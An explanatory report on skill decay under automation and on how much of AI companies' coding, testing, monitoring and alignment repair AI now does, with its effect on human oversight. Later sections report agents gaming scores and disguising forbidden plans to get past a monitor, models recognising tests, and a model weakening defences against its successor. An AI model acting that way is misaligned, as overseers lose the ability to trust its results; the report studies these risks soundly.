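If a machine clears most of its own faults, its technicians have fewer puzzling ones to tell stories about, and if the company halves the crew, fewer people hear each story. A crew could therefore lose some of its shared knowledge before any member's own skill fades. Orr's evidence is detailed, but it comes from one company and does not show how much faster technicians found faults because of the stories.

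### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers have a great deal of data on how individuals lose skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on people who learned a skill and were tested again after a period of disuse. They had lost half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Losing accuracy first is worse for a technician than losing speed first, because a quick but wrong diagnosis can mean replacing a working part and leaving the fault in place.

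Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate, after a year without practice, someone who was average at the end of training would rank in about the bottom sixth of a newly trained group.

These figures are only a rough guide to diagnosis, because they cover skills with a physical component. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the analysis, excludes tests in which people only recite a procedure or recognise the right answer. The analysis would cover placing a probe on a circuit, but not working out what the reading means.

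Studies suggest that pilots lose the mental skills of flying faster than the manual ones. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

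*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a simulator. They could mostly still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

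Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that warns of such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
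| Got into difficulty | 12 strayed from their altitude | 6 strayed from their heading | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out in time which instrument to believe. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Those who said they practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

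Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. They may have lost skill through years of not following what the computer was doing, or they may have been less attentive that day. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so the study shows that diagnosis was weak but not how much skill had been lost. Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure a loss, but after complete inactivity rather than after time spent supervising a computer.

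### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known study of AI and lost skill, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared doctors' results before and after AI was introduced. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They used it on some days and not on others. The study covered only examinations done without the software, in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years of experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

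But the clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the searching happens.

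The fall was also uneven: the five female doctors' average rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that clinics with unusually high rates at the start may have partly returned to normal.

The results from examinations with the software are the hardest to explain by deskilling. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced, even though randomised trials suggest that such software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Heavier workloads or healthier patients could have lowered the rates both with and without the software. A loss of skill could also have lowered both if the software made up for only part of it.

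The doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without help, so three months of reduced practice seems unlikely to explain such a large loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be a change of habit, which might be much faster to reverse than a loss of skill.

Other specialists disagreed about the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Okumura and colleagues' editorial on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". A trial that randomly assigned doctors, not just days, to work with or without the software for a year would be much more informative than either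 study.

There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues searched three databases and the references of the papers they found, which yielded 22 works on the subject. Six were interview studies and the others were reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so none was an experiment.

### People who learn with AI from the start

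Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never get the chance to learn. Upskilling inhibition matters for the next generation of maintainers and auditors, and it is easier to test than deskilling because researchers can choose a skill that no participant has learned yet.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. That group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

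The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably why they did better. The comparison by question type was not part of the original plan, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn to diagnose by dealing with things that go wrong.

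Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more skilled to begin with.

Shen and Tamkin measured failure to learn a new skill rather than loss of an existing one. They tested only one software library, immediately after at most 35 minutes of work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in finding this result. In the first trial run, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

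Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials by Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes, all of which tested people after taking the AI away.

| Trial | Participants | Later results without AI, compared with people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school students across the whole trial | 17% lower in a mathematics exam |
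| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 across several trials | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting at least a week |

The two chatbots in the trial by Bastani and colleagues used the same AI model, so the harm probably came from getting answers instead of hints. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked for explanations kept most of their gains, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost theirs. Fan concludes that these studies are too small and too specific to support a claim about whole populations in either direction. Most also tested students on school or university subjects, which have known answers, unlike a fault nobody has seen before.

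A company may find it hard to tell which kind of learning it is getting. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their results with AI overstated how well they did without it afterwards. In the final stage, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though people who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask.

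Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same difference in the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Heavier reliance on AI went with smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to let it do their practice for them, but not among those who used it alongside their own practice. Two programmers can therefore hand in equally good work made with AI and have learned very different amounts. Yao could not assign people to either way of working, so their motivation may explain some of the difference.

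### A loss that came to light by accident

Organisational forgetting is hard to study because companies seldom take away a tool that works. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that did take away such a tool, software that accounted for its fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and produced the reports. The staff had lost skills they needed to do the work themselves, but this became clear only after managers decided to stop using the software, which had seemed to work well.

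Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) explain the loss as a loop in a later paper on the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. As staff and managers came to trust the software more, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking its results. As their skills declined, they became more dependent on it. The loss can go unnoticed by both workers and managers because correct reports keep appearing.

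In this case, people did lose a skill they once had, but researchers reconstructed the loss afterwards at a single company, so the case doesn't show how fast it happened. It is also unclear whether the company would have been better off without the software. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

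### Does skill disappear or move elsewhere?

The manager's view has a long history. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that employers break skilled work into simple, standardised tasks to pay less for it and control it more closely. Critics replied that he idealised the old crafts, underestimated workers' ability to resist, and overlooked the skilled jobs that new technology created. On their view, a technician who can no longer adjust a relay has lost nothing of value once the relays are gone, and has probably learned some electronics instead.

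The same argument applies to AI. Natali and colleagues describe optimists who compare AI to the stethoscope, which gave doctors a new skill without replacing their judgement. A good AI tutor might also teach diagnosis to people who would otherwise have no expert to learn from, and the results of Contractor and Reyes provide some evidence for this.

Job adverts offer some support. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million adverts from Chinese listed companies between 2018 and 2022 and found that companies that adopted AI asked for a wider range of skills. Some of these skills were missing from the 2018 occupational standards but appeared in the 2022 update. But adverts list the skills employers want, which the people they hire may not have. Chen and colleagues also think AI helped companies describe their existing requirements more precisely, in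 which case part of the increase came from better adverts rather than more demanding jobs.

Both sides can be right about skill in general, because people tend to become good at whatever they do every day. The disagreement that matters for auditing is whether the new daily work still includes finding faults. The pilots had mastered the flight computer, yet many did not check one instrument against another when they needed to. The programmers who used an assistant completed their tasks, but they trailed the others most at finding errors. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question, but both suggest that learning the new skills does not automatically make people good at diagnosis.

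Skill can also be lost between generations. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the management researcher Matt Beane says that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while junior ones lose the chance to learn by working alongside them. If so, a company's output would improve for as long as its senior engineers stayed. If 8% of them left each year, more than half would still be there after eight years.

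## How much of their own testing and repair do AI systems do?

People can stay good at finding faults in AI systems only if they keep doing some of that work. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at every stage of maintenance, from writing code to retraining misbehaving models, while people mostly set goals and approved results.

### Writing the code

An AI company's code includes the programs that train its models, test them and monitor them in use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite similar public figures from the leaders of OpenAI and Google, but the companies do not all count the same thing.

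| Company | Share written by AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code that the company can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic, leaders' estimate | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| OpenAI | 80% | The company's code, according to its president in an interview |
| Google | 75% | New code across Google that AI generated and engineers approved |

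*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's share had been 50% earlier in the year. Anthropic's 80% is probably a little low, because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software. But all these figures measure volume, so a line that sets the threshold for a safety alarm counts the same as a line that changes the colour of a button.

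Claude also reviews each proposed code change at Anthropic, looking for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When Anthropic tried this automated reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is low diagnostic coverage, but the sample was hard because those bugs had all got past the company's other checks. Anthropic does not report what share of sound changes the reviewer wrongly flagged.

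Anthropic says its human engineers wrote the old code. If Claude now writes most of the code and also reviews it, it may overlook the same mistakes in review that it made in writing, and could catch a smaller share of new bugs than of old ones. People also still review code, but Anthropic says they have become a bottleneck.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its own research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. As Bodkin and colleagues quote it, leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person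 supervises, corrects course and approves the output.

More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher. In roughly two-thirds of the work, Claude worked with people but did not lead. None of it was fully autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement, so Claude measured its own share of the work. The estimate could be too high or too low. For example, an agent's work leaves a detailed log, while an engineer's thinking away from the computer leaves no record, which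 would make the AI's share look too large. Engineers could check the estimate by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks themselves.

The 26% is also an average over all research and development, so it doesn't measure the share of testing and repair that Claude leads. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

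METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that AI could be fully developing its own successors in less than a year if the trend continues. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. This is compatible with METR's estimate, which is about how fast models improve rather than how fast people and AI get research done.

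Readers have little means of checking the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### Running tests and watching the system in use

AI now does much of the testing of AI. A simple program can mark tests with fixed answers, but developers often use another model to grade open answers. An open-source tool called Petri simulates whole conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, then scores them. People choose which behaviours to test for and decide what score is good enough.

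An AI judge may favour AI suggestions, and Anthropic checked for this bias in one of its own experiments. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, often while trying to explain a failure such as a training run that kept crashing. Various Claude models then proposed a next step without seeing what happened afterwards. A Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it did not simply side with the AI. Neither set of moments is typical of ordinary work, so the results don't show whether Claude or the researchers chose better overall.

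Anthropic uses software to monitor the agents working inside the company. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions and found that a monitor that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 20,000 in all. Another monitor checks the records of finished work. IT之家 reports that this second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

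People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so whether they catch serious problems depends largely on how well the software ranks the transcripts. If 1% of the flagged transcripts showed a serious problem, people would see at most 50 of the 1,000 serious cases each week. Reviewers could test the ranking by reading a random sample of the other flagged transcripts. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, which still allows for almost 1,000 serious cases a week. To be equally confident that there were fewer than 100, they would have to read about 3,000 and find nothing serious.

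An AI's work could also be easier to audit than the same work by a person. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave far more records than human researchers do, including logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously in a way that few employees would accept. But records help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the Boeing 777's fault message.

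### Diagnosing a failure

ByteDance's Minder could detect a faulty computer without identifying the fault. Newer agents can also look for the cause. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little written context. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

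In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, partly because fixing other people's bugs requires learning so much unfamiliar background.

Anthropic runs these systems, but it also sells the model that repaired them, and it chose which cases to describe. A full count of failures, including those the agent could not fix, would be more useful evidence. Reflection published such a count for its training campaign, but its software mostly restarted jobs or replaced machines, which requires much less understanding than tracing a crash to one setting. In telephone networks, NTT's repair software still needs people to solve each new kind of fault.

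Anthropic says that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decided what counted as success. If the figure is about right, engineers still had to step in on about a quarter of these tasks, presumably the harder ones. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### Correcting a model's behaviour

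Developers can't fix a trained model by patching faulty lines, as an engineer or an agent can with ordinary code, so they usually change its behaviour by training it further on new examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. The study covered ten alignment failures, or ways a model can fail to behave as people intend, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

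For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model and three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions or copying answers from a stronger model. Each agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring and shared the result with the other agents.

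The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the gap closed across the benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

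The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their best methods also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri's simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

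Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities, so the agents faced little competition. A fairer comparison would let people run experiments for the same 48 hours.

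Another part of the study is less affected by these problems. The researchers started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Expert suggestions about where to begin seem to have added little for this kind of task.

The monitoring software confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the model didn't recognise.

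In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best retrained version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to improve its method, so the scores probably overstate how close the two versions were in general. Still, the trial shows that one Claude model can already do a substantial part of the repair work on another.

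### What the benchmarks leave out

"Well-characterized" in the study's title means people already know about a failure and can measure it. Chen and colleagues say their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix those would take far longer than 30 minutes. The coverage estimate for the Qantas aircraft's faulty unit had the same limit.

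*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the greater danger lies in research that no benchmark can settle, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Agents could make systematic errors in this work that neither they nor people notice. The company would then release an unsafe model believing it had shown the model was safe, and this could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. The success on ten measurable failures does not count against this argument, because that study deliberately chose problems where a score could replace human judgement.

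### Circular dependence

AI companies sometimes argue that a model is safe in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would take both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person, and tests suggested that the model did not have both. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

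The reviewers describe how a model already in use could weaken the company's defences against the next model. It might do so on purpose, or staff might rely on it so heavily that their own checks decline. The next model could then exploit the weakened defences.

This makes the safety argument partly circular. Suppose model A helps write the tests for model B, and the tests miss one kind of deception. Model B is deceptive in that way but passes, and then helps write the tests for model C. Each model's clean record depends on the work of the model before it. A plant would have the same problem if technicians adjusted its test gauge to match its transmitters and then used the gauge to check them.

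The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it. AI now writes and reviews a large share of software changes.

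### How far the comparison with equipment holds

AT&T's engineers knew what every circuit in No. 1 ESS was supposed to do, but nobody has a full specification of how a trained model should behave or a full explanation of why it behaves as it does. An auditor therefore can't compare the model with its design and has to judge much of its behaviour by whether it seems acceptable.

Replacing a circuit card returned the exchange to a known condition, but retraining changes the whole model. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. They checked for damage to only a few abilities, so a repair method could have harmed others without anyone noticing. An auditor therefore has some reason to repeat every important test after a repair, not just the one that failed.

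Unlike a valve, a model can also learn what its test looks like, and some of the agents in the alignment study tried to mislead their reviewer. When Sonnet 5 retrained Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any method that made Opus 4.8 more likely to recognise that it was being tested, because it might then behave well only during tests.

The formula for hidden failures doesn't apply well to AI models either. It assumes that a device fails at a steady rate, which engineers can estimate from years of use, but companies replace their models within months. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can also search for the one request in a million that works, whereas a fault that rare in a pressure valve might never matter.

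Other lessons apply better to AI. Coverage for an AI test is still measured only against the failures someone has listed. Common-cause failure may be an even greater danger than it was for AT&T's 114 switches, because copies of one model can write the code, review it and monitor the result. The NRC's answer to shared drift was to keep calibrating at least one transmitter in each group by hand. The equivalent for AI would be to keep some tests that no related model has written, graded or seen.

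Planting faults is easier with AI than it was with aircraft, because a company can copy a model and damage only the copy. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI to sabotage experiments, then checking whether the company's monitoring catches it. The same exercise could measure how well people find the sabotage without AI help. The records on avionics and telephone technicians contain no comparable measurement.

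The history of technicians is least helpful on where auditors' skill would come from. Avionics and telephone technicians had learned to trace faults before machines took over the work, so their employers had a skill to preserve. Engineers have that kind of skill with the code and computers around a model, and can lose it in the same way. But nobody has yet learned to trace a model's behaviour to its causes as reliably as a technician could trace a dead line to a relay. Auditors would have to develop much of that skill for the first time, while AI is already doing a growing share of the work they might learn it from.

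## Do the people responsible for AI systems still understand them?

An outside auditor usually starts by asking the people who built a system how it works and how it has failed. At AI companies, those people now direct agents that write most of the code, so they may not know the answers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce, so the evidence of their understanding is indirect.

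### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues say that people oversee AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for it. The oversight gap is the part that nobody does:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

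The formula omits capacity because a company may have capable reviewers and not use them, to save money or through carelessness. BP's instrument technicians at Texas City could have checked the alarms before the startup, but their supervisors turned them away.

Reading time gives a rough measure of how far human review can fall behind. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read all the code. If one engineer's daily output took a colleague half an hour to read in 2024, reading the 2026 output as carefully would take four hours. A colleague who still spent half an hour would fall three and a half hours short each day.

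Automation could also narrow the gap. If agents do the routine coding, researchers have more time for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers may use that time to make models more capable instead. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and more capable models may make fewer mistakes.

Agents produce more code and run more experiments per hour than people do, and their results may depend on mathematics that the staff do not know. A company may decide it needs fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Better agents do not necessarily reduce the need for oversight. An agent that makes half as many errors per thousand lines as a person, but writes eight times as many lines, leaves four times as many errors to find.

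### Who still reviews the code?

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of a widening gap in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Programmers already had chatbots and autocomplete tools in early 2024, so the earlier period also includes some AI-assisted work.

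The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else can review before they are merged. Many AI tools leave a trace in a pull request, such as a standard footer, and by the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had one. The real share of AI-assisted pull requests was higher, because some tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

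The table shows how much human review the merged pull requests received. A pull request counts as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The comment rates cover only reviewed pull requests. High-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and their early 2024 figures are calculated from the study's monthly data.

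| Type of pull request | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.84 | 0.80 |

Comments on pull requests fell to 46% of their early 2024 rate where the researchers detected no AI, and to 36% where they did. But people still reviewed about the same share of the pull requests with no detected AI. The review rate for those with detected AI was about eight percentage points lower in a typical month, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were about 78% in June 2026. The lower rate therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI-written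 code for the size of their teams.

The overall share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, because the high-volume accounts grew from 5% of merged pull requests to 15% and people reviewed a smaller share of their work. Without those accounts, the share hardly changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. Bodkin and colleagues identified them only by volume, so the accounts' pull requests may or may not contain AI-written code. In projects active throughout the study, the review rate for these accounts fell less, to about 40%.

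### Fewer comments on longer changes

Comments per thousand lines fell partly because reviewers commented less on each pull request and partly because pull requests got longer. In early 2024, a reviewed pull request with no detected AI averaged 1.45 comments on about 370 lines. In June 2026, such a pull request averaged 1.10 comments, about a quarter fewer, on about 600 lines. Pull requests with detected AI averaged 1.11 comments on about 770 lines. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which reviewers would not normally read line by line, so some of the fall may not reflect less careful reading.

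Comments are also only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may leave none because they read every line and agreed with it, or because they approved the change without opening it. Fewer comments could mean that the code has improved, or that an AI reviewer has already caught the small mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues accept that falling figures do not prove reviewers understand the code poorly, and that steady figures are not evidence that they understand it well. They also cite earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and in which participation in reviews helped to predict how many defects appeared after release. Comments therefore provide some information about understanding, but not enough to measure it.

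By 2026, much of the code in which no AI use was detected was probably also partly written by AI, which may be why its comment rate fell almost as far. The study covers public projects, while the code that trains and monitors the leading models is mostly private. Researchers could test whether comments reflect understanding by asking a sample of reviewers to explain, without AI help, changes they had approved, then comparing the explanations with the comments they left. Bodkin and colleagues propose similar comprehension audits.

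### Researchers describe their own work

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on how much of its code Claude writes, includes remarks by unnamed employees. One had not written any code for about five months. Another, describing days when everything breaks, wrote that "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third said that staff used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and now ask Claude, which is faster, but that each such request is "a lost bid for human collaboration". If that is common, AI researchers may be swapping fewer of the kind of stories from which Xerox's repair technicians learned about baffling faults.

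Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote another line from it, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote posts by an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who said staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code", roon added.

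These remarks show that some researchers at both companies have stopped reading code or following their own projects, but not how many. Anthropic chose which of its employees' remarks to publish, and Selsam was arguing that AI is extremely dangerous. Selsam also thinks people still do work that AI has not clearly sped up, such as designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments and deciding what to scale up. A researcher could follow an experiment closely without reading the code that ran it.

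A survey would be better evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company could also have asked them when they last read all the code written by an agent, or asked them to explain how one of their recent projects worked.

Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task less often than they did a year earlier. The company attributes this to better work by Claude. That is plausible, but staff would also step in less often if they were following the work less closely.

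Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described having people read less as a goal. Bodkin and colleagues report that he published a list of steps by which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic on the third, where people manage agents only by exception. He said the company was working towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

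There is a good argument that losing this expertise is harmless. Most programmers never read the machine code that a computer runs. They write in a higher-level language, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. Programmers who stopped reading machine code decades ago lost a skill but probably built better software. Chan and colleagues use this history to suggest how automation could improve oversight, because higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

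The comparison between agents and compilers holds only to the extent that agents are as reliable. A compiler translates exact instructions according to published rules, and compiler bugs are rare. An agent starts from a loose request and decides the rest, including things its user may not realise needed deciding. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, Claude still failed or needed correction about a quarter of the time in May 2026. People who do not read the code need some other way to tell which tasks went wrong.

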